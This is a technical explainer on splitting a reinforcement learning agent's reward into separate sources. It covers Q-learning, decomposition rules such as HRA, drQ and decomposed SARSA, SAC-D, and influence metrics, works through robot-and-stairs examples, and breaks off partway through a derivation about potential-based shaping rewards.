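# Explaining a reinforcement learning agent by splitting its reward into sources

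## What is lost when an agent's rewards are added together?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and it is often a sum. A designer who wants a delivery robot to arrive quickly and undamaged might give it points for reaching its destination, subtract points for collisions, and add the two. The robot then learns only from the total. It may behave very well, but its learned values will not show whether it takes a detour to avoid collisions or because the detour is quicker.

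Research in explainable reinforcement learning tries to answer questions of this kind. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in the field. One family of methods keeps the named parts of the reward, called reward sources, separate and learns something about each. Ordinary training adds the sources together and loses this separate information.

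### How an agent learns values

A state is a description of the agent's situation at one moment, such as a robot's position on a floor plan. In each state the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to choose actions. Most of the theory assumes that once the present state is known, earlier states make no difference to what happens next, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains. An episode is a run from a starting state to an end point.

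Rewards that come later usually count for less. The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less: with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes with the next move, as 9 if it comes one move later, and as 8.1 if it comes one move later still. The quantity that ties all this to a decision is the Q-value. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the discounted reward to expect when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on:

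Q^π(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The E stands for an average over all possible random outcomes, and "expect" has only this statistical sense here. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy needs nothing else to choose its actions. It takes the available action with the highest Q-value, which makes its policy "greedy".

Nobody has to add up whole futures to find these numbers. The Bellman equation expresses each Q-value through the Q-values one move later:

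Q^π(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q^π(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward for the current move, s′ the state it leads to, and a′ the action that π picks there. For the best possible policy, a′ is simply the action with the highest Q-value in s′. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, turns this into a rule for learning from experience. In the form that Saulières gives, the agent makes a move and then corrects its old estimate:

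Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a newer one that includes the reward just received. The learning rate α sets how much of this gap the agent closes at each step.

### A short route past the stairs and a long one around them

A small example can be worked out by hand. A robot starts at S and has two sources of reward, +10 for reaching the goal and −10 for landing on the stairs. Either event ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. The action "short" takes the robot to A, a spot beside the stairs, where it can go forward or sideways. The action "long" commits it to a route of five moves, including this one, with no stairs in reach.

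| State | Action | What follows | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | forward | goal with probability 0.8, stairs with probability 0.2 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6 |
| A | sideways | stairs for certain | −10 |
| S | short | A, with no reward on the way | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 |
| S | long | goal for certain, on the fifth move | 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.561 |

The Bellman equation gives short a value of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, because the move itself earns nothing and the better action at A is worth 6. For long, the 10 at the end is multiplied by 0.9 for each step back along the route, giving 9, 8.1, 7.29 and finally 6.561. The agent chooses long because its value is higher.

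These figures assume that the robot acts greedily at A. During training it cannot always do so, because an agent that only takes the best-looking action never learns about the others. A common remedy is to act at random a small fraction of the time. In Murphy's example, an agent with two actions acts at random 10 per cent of the time, so it takes the worse-looking action 5 per cent of the time. A robot that explores this way steps sideways onto the stairs on one visit to A in twenty. For that robot, A is worth 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × (−10) = 5.2, and short is worth 4.68.

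Both 4.68 and 5.4 are correct, but for different policies. On-policy methods learn the values of the policy the agent is following, including its stumbles. Off-policy methods learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose. Q-learning, the example in *Learning to Play*, learns the values of the best policy however the agent behaves while it gathers experience. The agent can't stumble on the long route, so that route's value is 6.561 under either policy. Any statement about what a reward is worth to an agent also depends on the policy. The stairs reduce the expected return more for the exploring robot than for the greedy one, even though the penalty, the map and the odds of slipping are the same for both.

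A table of Q-values works for a map with a handful of states but not for a robot that sees through a camera. Deep Q-networks replace the table with a neural network, but the network still learns from a temporal-difference target (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

Actor-critic methods use two models, an actor that selects actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. According to *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025), the actor improves by using the critic's temporal-difference error as feedback.

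### One number for everything

Adding rewards together gives an agent a single scale on which to compare any two actions, which it needs in order to choose. Some researchers go further and hold that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. Murphy, who discusses this "reward hypothesis", remarks that its truth depends on what one means by goals and purposes. In the stairs example, the designer who chose +10 and −10 also set an exchange rate, intentionally or not, at which one fall cancels one arrival. The trained agent acts on that rate in every state.

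When rewards are added together, the Q-value doesn't show how it came about, because danger, delay and a smaller prize all lower it. The value of short would still be 5.4 if there were no stairs and A led for certain to a prize of 6. A completely safe route that reached the goal in seven moves would be worth 5.31, and the ordinary error of a learned estimate could hide the difference.

When the robot slips at A, the simulator's code has just computed the stairs penalty, so the source of the −10 is available, but the update uses only the amount. Starting from zero with α = 0.1, one success raises the entry for forward to 1, and a slip straight afterwards lowers it to −0.1. After many trials the entry hovers around 6, a single number that mixes the effects of successes and slips. At S, the reward for taking short is always zero, so the update to the entry for short only copies back a discounted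 version of the best number at A. No update at S involves the stairs penalty directly, although the penalty is part of the reason that entry is as low as it is.

In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) argue that a Q-value condenses future experience into one real number because the policy needs no more than that to act. In their example, a user expects a robot to go up, towards what looks like the shorter way to the goal, but it goes down. From the policy alone, the user can learn only that down has the higher expected utility, which is correct but of little use. A user who knows that the upper route passes close to some stairs can predict the robot better next time, or block off the stairs. To give explanations like this, Alabdulkarim and colleagues train extra models alongside the policy, called influence predictors, one for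 each reward source.

Calling the policy devoid of any other information that could serve an explanation overstates the loss somewhat. The −10 for sideways at A is a clue, and a person who had the whole table and the map could find others. But the table doesn't identify the source of the penalty. If the stairs had also been noisy, and noise had its own penalty, the table would show only the sum of the two penalties.

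Splitting the total by source shows which reward each part comes from, but not how likely that reward is or when it would come. A separate figure for the stairs would still be an average, so a one-in-five chance of losing 10 would look the same as a certain loss of 2.

### Three things one might be asking

Somebody who asks how the stairs penalty shapes the robot's policy could have any of these questions in mind:

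1. How much reward from this source does the agent expect after a given action?
2. Would the agent choose differently in this state if the source did not count?
3. What policy would training have produced without the source?

These questions are easy to confuse, and their answers can conflict. An expected reward describes a single action, whereas a choice depends on the difference between the expected rewards of two or more actions. All of long's expected reward of 6.561 comes from the goal. Yet the robot would still choose long if the goal gave no reward, because short would still carry a risk of falling and long has none. The stairs penalty contributes nothing to the value of long, but it is why the robot chooses long. Without the penalty, short would be worth 7.2 and the robot would choose it instead. At A, the robot is right next to the stairs, but the penalty doesn't affect its choice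 there because forward is better than sideways with or without it.

What training would have produced without a source is a question about a second agent, one that never encountered that source. On the current map, an agent trained without the penalty would go short. Removing the penalty from the first agent's totals at S gives the same answer, but only by coincidence. Suppose A had a third action, "careful", which always reaches the goal in five moves. It is worth 6.561, more than the 6 for forward, so the robot would choose careful at A. Short would then be worth 5.905, and the robot at S would still go long. Neither route would carry any risk of a fall, so removing the penalty at S, with the robot's later behaviour held fixed, would change neither total and would wrongly suggest that the stairs don't affect the choice. An agent trained without the penalty would go forward at A, which would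 make short worth 7.2, so it would go short at S. The penalty affects the choice at S because it makes the robot careful at A, which lowers the value of short.

Rewards also affect what an agent experiences while it learns. Suppose the long route were full of dead ends, and the designer added a small bonus for each move in the right direction. This bonus is a shaping reward, which guides learning but isn't part of the real aim. An untrained robot moving at random might almost never reach the goal by the long route, but the bonus would get it there often enough to learn what the goal is worth. After that, the goal's reward alone would keep the long route's value above the short route's, so the bonus would not change the robot's choice at S. Without the bonus during training, however, the robot might never have learned to take the long route. A developer who looked only at the trained robot's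 choices could easily decide that the bonus was useless and delete it before the next training run.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) sorts explanations by whether they concern the immediate context of single actions, the learning process and the components of the task, or long-term behaviour. It puts methods that split the reward in the second group, along with methods that look for influential moments in training. One of the latter, by Gottesman and colleagues (2020), finds the recorded steps whose removal would most change the estimated Q-values. Grouping them makes sense for a survey, but the two kinds of method answer different questions. The survey notes that split Q-values show the trade-offs between actions, and that showing which experiences shaped each part takes a further step. It also warns against letting users read a causal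 relationship into an explanation that gives only a correlation.

The direct way to test whether a reward source shaped what the agent learned in training is to train again without that source and compare the policies. This can take a lot of compute, and one extra run may not be enough to tell, because two runs with identical rewards can end in different policies.

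## How can expected reward be split exactly by source?

Finding how much reward the current agent can expect from each source takes much less work than training a second agent to learn what a source did during learning. If the reward is a sum over sources, every Q-value is also a sum, with one part per source. Each part, called a component value, is the discounted reward the agent can expect from one source after taking action a in state s and then following its own policy. Researchers call an agent's learning of these parts side by side, so that they add up to its Q-value, value decomposition.

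### Why the parts add up

Write r_c(t) for the reward that arrives from source c after t further moves. The component value for that source has the same form as an ordinary Q-value, with everything but c left out:

Q_c^π(s, a) = E[ r_c(0) + γ r_c(1) + γ² r_c(2) + … ]

The full Q-value counts the rewards from all sources at every move, and three small steps take it apart:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Σ_c r_c(t) ]

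= E[ Σ_c Σₜ γᵗ r_c(t) ]

= Σ_c E[ Σₜ γᵗ r_c(t) ]

= Σ_c Q_c^π(s, a)

The second line only changes the order of addition, summing all the goal rewards and then all the stairs penalties instead of going move by move. The next step uses the linearity of expectation, which says that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. This holds even when the quantities depend on one another, as they do here because a robot that falls on the stairs can't reach the goal on the same run. The last line is the definition of a component value.

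Applied to the robot at S, the formula gives these figures:

| Action at S | From the goal | From the stairs | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 | 0.9 × 0.2 × (−10) = −1.8 | 5.4 |
| long | 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.561 | 0 | 6.561 |

Besides additive rewards, the proof requires that every source use the same discount factor and that every average run over the same possible futures, which means the same policy, whether good or bad. For the exploring robot, the expected reward of short splits into 6.84 from the goal and −2.16 from the stairs, which add up to the earlier 4.68. Exploration lowers the goal's part as well, because a robot that has stepped onto the stairs can no longer win the prize.

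In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) prove a slightly more general version in which each source has a weight. The component values don't include the weights, so a developer can change the weights without relearning the values. If the stairs penalty were doubled, short would be worth 7.2 − 3.6 = 3.6 under the robot's current behavior. Retraining the robot with the doubled penalty might change its behavior, and the old component values would then no longer apply.

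### Which next move to assume

The figures above come from known odds. An agent that has to learn them from experience can keep one table of estimates per source and correct each table after every move:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α ( r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′) − Q_c(s, a) )

To split expected reward exactly by source, the simulator has to pass on each type of reward separately, which is usually a small change to the code. Erwig, Fern and colleagues make this change in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, a poster on programs that learn some of their own decisions. They replace a single call that passes on the reward with a loop that passes on each type in turn.

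The harder matter is a′, the action that the update assumes in the next state. Ordinary Q-learning takes the action with the highest Q-value there, but with several tables it isn't obvious whose highest value should count. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, write three methods as a single algorithm in which only this choice differs:

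- The hybrid reward architecture, or HRA, lets each source use its own best action: the a′ that maximises Q_c(s′, a′).
- Decomposed SARSA uses the action that the agent really takes next, including any random exploratory one. (The name SARSA spells out the data in one update: state, action, reward, state, action.)
- Decomposed reward Q-learning, or drQ, uses the action with the highest sum over all sources, which is also what the agent would do if it stopped exploring.

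On the original stairs map HRA and drQ agree, because forward is the better action at A for both sources. They come apart once A also has the action "careful", the detour that always reaches the goal in five moves. The goal on its own favours forward (8 against 6.561), while the stairs on their own favour careful (0 against −2). Suppose the exploring robot acts at random 10 per cent of the time, choosing evenly among the three actions at A. The rules then settle on these values for short:

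| Rule | Action assumed at A | From the goal | From the stairs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | forward for the goal, careful for the stairs | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Decomposed SARSA | careful, with occasional random moves | 5.75 | −0.36 | 5.39 |
| drQ | careful | 5.905 | 0 | 5.905 |

HRA's total for short combines the quick arrival of the risky route with the safety of the careful one, although no policy can get both. That total is 7.2, compared with 6.561 for long, so the robot goes short. At A, it compares the totals for single actions, finds careful better than forward, and takes the detour. It gets 5.905, when going long would have given it 6.561.

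HRA can overestimate values but never underestimate them, because it adds up the best values of the separate sources, whereas the correct calculation takes the best of the added values. A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sum. In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) give an example in which an agent can collect one prize, collect another, or stay where it is, and collecting either prize ends the episode. If each prize is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, HRA values each prize-collecting action at 10. It values staying at 9 + 9 = 18, because each source's estimate assumes that its own prize comes next, so the agent stays put forever. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. They prove that attractors cannot occur if, for every source, no action is worse than waiting a turn, but they add that navigation tasks inherently fail this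 condition, since a step towards one goal is often a step away from another.

Decomposed SARSA avoids this flaw because its component values are correct for the policy the agent follows while exploring. But developers usually switch exploration off after training, and the −0.36 in the table then describes a danger the robot no longer faces. Exploring less would shrink the figure, but as Juozapaitis and colleagues point out, an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent can learn those values only by trying those actions.

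### Why decomposed Q-learning settles on the right values

The drQ corrections for all sources add up to exactly the correction that ordinary Q-learning would make to the total. Laroche and colleagues prove this for Q-values stored in tables, provided each source's learner sees the full state. The total therefore converges to the best policy's Q-values under the usual conditions for Q-learning, which are that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that the learning rates shrink slowly enough that learning doesn't stop early.

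This does not show that the separate tables also converge, since they could in principle drift in opposite directions while their sum stays correct. The standard proof for Q-learning relies on a contraction, in which each full round of updates brings any two sets of estimates closer together. The drQ update for a single source lacks this property early in training. A tiny change in the stairs table can alter which action has the highest sum at A, and the goal table's target then jumps from 8 to 6.561 although nothing about the goal has changed.

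Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the property appears after a finite number of updates. By then the totals are accurate enough to rank the actions correctly, so a′ stops changing and each table evaluates one fixed policy. Its estimates converge to the component values of the optimal policy. HRA also converges, but to values that belong to a different policy for each source, and decomposed SARSA converges to those of the exploring policy. Two optimal policies can have the same total everywhere and still split it differently, so the component values are unique only once the agent breaks exact ties in a fixed way.

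The theorem applies when the learned values are stored in a table. For larger problems, Juozapaitis and colleagues also give a deep Q-network version of each rule, which they test with experiments but don't prove correct.

### A test on a map of cliffs and gold

Cliffworld is a grid small enough for Juozapaitis and colleagues to calculate the true component values. Its cells can hold cliffs (−10), gold bars (+10), a monster and two treasure chests (+1 and +15). An episode ends at a cliff, the monster or a chest, but not at the gold. The paper gives the monster's reward as −2 in the map's caption but −20 in the main text. The agent should avoid the monster in either case, but the size of any error in the monster's component would depend on which value the experiment used.

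They trained an agent with each rule five times, on a version of the map without random slips. At each stage of training, they used the map to compute the true component values of the agent's current greedy policy, then measured the average gap between these and the learned values. For drQ and decomposed SARSA, the gap fell to nearly zero and the agents found the best route. For HRA, the gap stayed large and the agent failed. Results were similar on a version with random movement.

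In the cell directly below the treasure, HRA's agent moved right, into the wall, and kept doing so until the episode ran out. HRA's estimate for the treasure was about the same as drQ's, but HRA also predicted gold after each of the three actions that didn't end the episode. An agent seeking only gold could bump into the wall and then walk back for the gold among the cliffs. HRA's agent never did, because the treasure component gave higher values to staying near the chest. With a discount factor of 0.99, one wasted move lowered the treasure component by 1 per cent and kept the full predicted value of gold the agent would never collect. The cell works just like the attractor in Laroche and colleagues' example.

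The test is strong evidence against explaining an agent with HRA's values. drQ and decomposed SARSA had nearly equal results, so the argument for preferring drQ is mostly theoretical. The networks were also linear, with one input per cell, which makes them equivalent to tables, so the test doesn't show whether larger networks keep the components accurate.

### How a faulty rule came to be popular

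The defect was known well before HRA. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent built out of subagents, each with its own reward and learning process. A central arbitrator adds their Q-values for each action and chooses the action with the highest sum. The paper found that the whole agent reaches an optimal policy if the subagents learn by SARSA, but a suboptimal one if each runs Q-learning for itself, as in HRA.

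*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) then used value functions that need not add up to a single total. It stores the general knowledge a mobile robot gathers from its sensors as a large number of these functions, each belonging to a small learner called a demon. Four settings define each function: a policy, a reward to add up, a rule for when to stop counting, and a final reward at that point. In a board game, for example, a reward of 1 per move makes the value function a forecast of how many moves are left. Off-policy methods let all the demons learn at once from whatever the robot does.

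The values that Horde's demons learn don't have to add up to the robot's own Q-value, because the demons follow many different policies. But a demon that followed the agent's own policy and counted only one reward source would learn a component value. Horde also has "control demons", which learn the best policy for their own reward and resemble the parts of HRA.

van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, took the idea of parallel learners back to a single task. Their aim was faster learning. A value function for one piece of fruit depends on little more than the positions of the agent and that fruit, which makes it easier to learn than one for the whole board. They state openly that acting on the sum is generally not optimal, and accept this in exchange for a simpler learning problem.

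The exchange improved performance in their tests. HRA clearly outperformed a deep Q-network with the same architecture on a task where an agent had to collect five fruits placed at random among ten possible spots on a 10 × 10 grid. It also scored above human level in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. The version that did best on the fruit task valued every source under a policy that moves at random, instead of using each source's best action. Van Seijen and colleagues use the linearity argument to show that these values sum correctly to the random policy's Q-values. The split is therefore exact for the random policy, but the agent instead chose the action with the highest sum, which worked well for finding fruit.

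In the same year, Laroche and colleagues, several of whom also worked on HRA, tested the different choices of a′ on a simplified Ms. Pac-Man. The rule with separate best actions became very unstable once they added noise. The rule that takes the best action for the sum reached similar scores and was robust to the noise. So even when speed is the only aim, whether to use HRA's rule depends on the task.

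### Splitting the critic of a robot that walks

All three rules pick the best action from a list. A walking robot has no such list, since its action is a set of continuous motor commands. In actor-critic methods, a separate policy network outputs the action, so MacGlashan and colleagues adapted a widely used method of this kind, soft actor-critic (SAC), and called the result SAC-D.

The critic has one output per reward source, and each output learns from its own source by the method's usual update. To improve the policy network, the algorithm uses the weighted sum of these outputs. Every output's update assumes the same next action, drawn from the agent's current policy, so the linearity argument applies and the parts all describe one agent. As in decomposed SARSA, that agent acts slightly randomly, because SAC samples its actions during training. When MacGlashan and colleagues evaluated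 the agent, they used the mean of the policy's distribution instead.

SAC also gives the agent a bonus for the entropy of its policy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its choices, so that the agent doesn't commit to one way of acting too soon. The agent maximises this bonus along with the task rewards, so the components wouldn't add up to the full objective without it. SAC-D therefore treats the bonus as another reward source with its own output. An agent with four named sources has five components, and the fifth can affect its choices even though it isn't one of the task's rewards.

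SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, which counters a tendency to overestimate. SAC-D compares the critics' totals and takes every component from the critic with the lower total. Suppose one critic predicts 8 from the goal and −3 from the stairs, for a total of 5, and the other predicts 7 and −1, for a total of 6. SAC-D uses 8 and −3. Taking the lower estimate separately for each source would instead give 7 and −3, a total of 4, which is lower than either critic's total. HRA makes the same kind of error in the opposite direction, so its total is too high.

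The components also share most of one network, and an adjustment that improves one output can make another worse. SAC-D has an optional remedy in conflict-averse gradient descent, or CAGrad, a method from research on learning several tasks at once. A gradient is the direction in which the network's weights should change to reduce an error. Plain training follows the average gradient g₀ over all components. CAGrad first looks for weights w, one per component, that minimise

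g_w · g₀ + c ‖g₀‖ ‖g_w‖

where g_w is the weighted average of the component gradients and c is a constant, 0.5 in these experiments. In effect, a component whose gradient is large and conflicts with the others gets a small weight, so one bad prediction can't drag the whole network with it. The change to the weights aims at the greatest improvement for the component that would otherwise do worst.

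### What the split cost on eight tasks

MacGlashan and colleagues compared these variants with ordinary SAC on eight simulated control tasks, one with a spacecraft lander and seven with walking or running machines. All eight tasks already computed their rewards as sums, so the researchers only had to expose the parts, which ranged from two for the "half cheetah" to nine for the lander. They used SAC training settings that others had published and trained ten policies per method on each task.

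The naive version of SAC-D, without the correction for twin critics or CAGrad, did significantly worse than SAC. With both, SAC-D scored slightly better than SAC overall, though its scores covered a wider range. It did much better on the hardest two-legged walking course. The researchers suspected this advantage might come from their set-up, in which data collection and learning ran on separate machines at their own speeds. They repeated the comparison with one learning step per move, and the advantage remained after a million steps. They make no strong claim about it, and improving on SAC wasn't their purpose.

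SAC-D without CAGrad failed on Ant, a four-legged runner. MacGlashan and colleagues traced the failure to how episodes end. Even an untrained ant rarely ends an episode by failing, so the stored experience contains few examples of such endings. When one occurs, all future reward for forward motion and survival is lost, along with all future motor costs, so every component's prediction is badly off. Ordinary SAC may have been less affected because it predicts only the total, in which the gains and costs partly cancel. When they trained on a version of Ant that never ends early, most of the gap between the two methods disappeared.

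CAGrad removed the problem on the original Ant too, but it is slow. On the hardest walking course, SAC made 174 training steps a second, SAC-D made 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad made only 26. The slowdown of about 18 per cent from SAC to SAC-D seems acceptable for a full set of component values. The further slowdown from CAGrad is harder to accept in a long training run, although MacGlashan and colleagues used a general-purpose solver for the extra calculation and expect that a faster one could replace it.

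The scores show that splitting the critic doesn't necessarily hurt the agent's performance. Individual components can still be inaccurate when the agent scores well, because errors of opposite sign can cancel in the total. In the lander task, for instance, the learned value of the crash penalty sometimes rose above zero, although a penalty's true value can never be positive. The same component values are also used to measure how strongly each source influences the chosen action.

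### Rewards that arrive in one piece

Many environments report only the total reward. In the Atari game Seaquest, for example, a submarine scores by shooting sharks and by rescuing divers, but the agent receives only the change in score. Letting the agent find the separate sources of reward itself is difficult because, as van Seijen and colleagues note, a reward function has infinitely many decompositions.

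The rewards in the stairs example could also be split another way. A designer could give −10 whenever the episode ends, plus +20 if it ends at the goal. The robot would receive the same total reward in every case and learn the same policy. But the component values of short would be −9 for ending the episode and 14.4 for the goal, instead of −1.8 for the stairs and 7.2 for the goal. For long they would be −6.561 and 13.122. Both splits add up exactly to 5.4 for short and 6.561 for long, so only the designer's intentions make one a better description than the other.

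Engineers can use the same freedom to split rewards for purely technical reasons. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) discusses an algorithm that works with the logarithms of values. Since logarithms don't exist for negative numbers, the algorithm learns one value function for the positive rewards and another for the negative ones. This split is correct, but it doesn't show a user how much reward the agent expects from sharks or divers.

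A method that learns its own split therefore needs another rule for choosing among splits. In *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019), Grimm and Singh look for splits in which the agent can collect each part without collecting the others, and no part is trivial. Their measure adds up the reward each part yields under its own best policy and subtracts the reward it yields under the best policies for the other parts. Splits that put the whole reward in one part or divide every reward in half score badly. However, their training procedure has to return the environment to arbitrary earlier states, which a simulator may allow but a physical robot doesn't.

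Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, dropped that requirement. Their network learns a probability distribution of future reward for each part, so it can distinguish a one-in-five chance of losing 10 from a certain loss of 2. It combines these distributions into one for the total by treating the parts as independent, which the researchers admit is an approximation. Only the total has to match the rewards that the agent receives. To encourage differences between the parts, an extra term in the training objective takes the action with the highest predicted value for each part and favors different predictions of total return after those actions.

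They tested the method with two and three parts on six Atari games, chosen because they have several kinds of reward. Over three runs per setting, it learned better than Rainbow, a strong variant of the deep Q-network. In Seaquest, one part became dominant when the submarine surfaced with divers and took on oxygen, and the other when the submarine shot sharks. The researchers also let each part control the submarine alone. One kept it near the surface, while the other attacked sharks until the oxygen ran out.

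This matches how a person would describe the game, which is encouraging. But people named the parts afterwards, based on what they observed, and the researchers chose the number of parts in advance. When they chose two, rescuing divers and surviving fell into the same part. Lin and colleagues describe the individual rewards they reconstruct from the parts as arbitrary, since the agent receives only the total.

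*RD²* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a later method by some of the same researchers, splits reward by what each part depends on instead of the behaviour it would produce. Each part should need only a small portion of the information in the state, and different parts should need different portions. The method learns values using the best action for the sum, as drQ does, according to *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021). This makes the component values consistent for whichever split the method finds, but it can't make the split unique. A designer who thinks of two rewards as separate may also find them merged because both depend on the same object on the screen.

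### Rewards that do not add

MacGlashan and colleagues limit their method to rewards that are weighted sums, though each part of the sum can be as complicated a function of the state as the designer likes. The argument fails when sources combine in another way. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 only if it arrives and the parcel is intact, and that each of these happens on 80 per cent of runs. If the same runs fail on both counts, the expected reward is 8. If no run fails on both counts, only 60 per cent of runs succeed and the expected reward is 6. The separate success rates for arrival and for the parcel are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those rates can recover the Q-value.

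The designer can sometimes rewrite a reward that depends on two conditions together as a sum. For example, a reward of 10 for arriving with an intact parcel equals 10 for arriving, plus −10 for arriving with a broken parcel. Linearity then holds again, and the component values are exact. But the −10 depends on both arrival and the parcel's condition, so the designer has to choose which source to assign it to. It would be equally correct to give 10 for an intact parcel and subtract 10 if the parcel is intact but the robot fails to arrive, yet the component values would differ for the same behaviour. Rewriting doesn't help if the objective combines whole-episode totals in a non-additive way, for example if the robot's score is the lower of its total for speed and its total for safety. The expected score then depends on how the two totals vary together from run to run, which can't be recovered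 from their separate expected values.

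## How can one tell whether a reward source changed a choice?

A reward source can affect a choice only if its component values differ between the actions. For the robot at S, the differences are:

| Source | short | long | Difference in favour of long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 7.2 | 6.561 | −0.639 |
| Stairs | −1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Total | 5.4 | 6.561 | 1.161 |

Because of these differences, the robot would take the short route if the stairs penalty were removed. It would still take the long route if the goal's reward were removed, because that reward on balance counts against the long route.

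Leaving out a source reverses the choice between two actions if the source favours the chosen action by more than that action's total lead. Here the stairs favour long by 1.8 and its total lead is 1.161, so leaving them out reverses the choice. The test gives only a yes or a no, so it doesn't show differences of degree. Any penalty above 3.55 keeps the robot on the long route, and the result is the same for a penalty of 4 as for one of 1,000.

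Testing one source at a time can also miss sources that matter, if any one of them is enough to produce the same choice. Suppose a fall on the stairs also makes a noise, which has its own penalty of 10. The short route is then worth 3.6. Leaving out either penalty alone raises that only to 5.4, so the robot still takes the long route and neither penalty appears to matter. If a developer deleted both penalties on this evidence, the robot would take the short route past the stairs.

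### The influence metric

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which introduced SAC-D, turns this test into a measure for continuous actions, such as a set of motor commands. MacGlashan and colleagues call this measure the influence metric. Unlike the influence predictors of Alabdulkarim and colleagues, it uses the agent's own component values.

The ideal version compares two optimal policies, π\* for the full reward and π\*_¬c for the reward without source c:

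I\*_c(s) = ‖ π\*(s) − π\*_¬c(s) ‖

The double bars stand for the straight-line distance between two actions, each treated as a list of numbers. Since this version needs a new optimal policy for every source, MacGlashan and colleagues replace it with a one-step version that keeps the agent's later behaviour fixed:

I_c^π(s) = ‖ argmaxₐ Q^π(s, a) − argmaxₐ Q_¬c^π(s, a) ‖

Here argmaxₐ gives the action with the highest value, and Q_¬c is the sum of all component values except that of c. This measure, called removal influence, applies the same test as at S but gives a distance instead of a yes or no.

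Searching a continuous range for the best action takes a lot of computing, and small errors in the learned values can move the answer a long way. The version that MacGlashan and colleagues use in practice therefore takes one small step uphill from the action ā that the policy currently selects. With step size λ and slope ∇Q, the step leads to ā + λ∇Q(s, ā). Subtracting the step without c from the step with everything included cancels ā and leaves

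I_c(s) = λ ‖ ∇Q^π(s, ā) − ∇Q_¬c^π(s, ā) ‖

To compare sources, they divide each result by the sum over all sources, which gives the fractional influence I_c / Σⱼ Iⱼ.

For actions chosen from a list, MacGlashan and colleagues suggest measuring a source's influence by a distance between probabilities, but they don't develop the idea. Suppose the robot chose at S with probabilities proportional to e^Q and acted greedily afterwards. It would go long 76 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent without the stairs penalty and 86 per cent without the goal. These changes in probability would give the stairs an influence of 0.41 and the goal an influence of 0.10, so the measure captures some of the differences in degree.

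### What the slope leaves out

MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate the metric with three sources and a two-dimensional action. Source 1 has little influence because source 2 outweighs it. Source 2 has a large influence because without it the policy would move towards the peak of source 1. Source 3 also has little influence because the value it adds, though large, is nearly the same for every action.

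The same pattern appears in a numerical example where a robot chooses only its speed, a. Promptness contributes −(a − 4)² to the total reward, collisions contribute −9(a − 1)², and carrying the parcel contributes 50 at any speed. The total is highest at a speed of 1.3.

| Source left out | New best speed | Change in speed | Slope of this source at 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptness | 1 | 0.3 | 5.4 |
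| Collisions | 4 | 2.7 | −5.4 |
| Parcel | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

The one-step version gives collisions 90 per cent of the influence and promptness 10 per cent, which fits the illustration, while the gradient version gives them 50 per cent each. Because Q minus Q_¬c is Q_c, the gradient formula reduces to λ‖∇Q_c‖, the steepness of the source's own component. At a smooth peak of Q, the components' slopes sum to zero, so the slopes for promptness and collisions must be equal in size and opposite in direction. With any number of sources, none can have a fractional influence above one half at such a peak. In the illustration, the selected action is near the peak but not on it, so the influences of sources 1 and 2 can differ.

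How far the best action would move also depends on how sharply the remaining values curve. Removing the promptness reward leaves a slope of 5.4 and a curvature of 18, so the best action moves by 0.3. Removing the collision reward leaves the same slope but a curvature of 2, so the best action moves by 2.7. The gradient version is useful for identifying sources whose values barely slope at the current action, like the parcel reward. A large fraction is weaker evidence that a source changed the choice, because removing that source might barely change the action.

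The metric also needs a learned Q-function that guides the policy. MacGlashan and colleagues caution that component values are less closely tied to decisions in methods that improve the policy directly from the rewards the agent collects.

### Shaping rewards that cancel out

A source can pay out on every move and still have no influence on any choice. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a kind of shaping reward with this property. The designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), usually a rough guess at how promising the state is, and adds a reward for each move from s to s′:

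F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discounted sum of these rewards, starting from state s₀, is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

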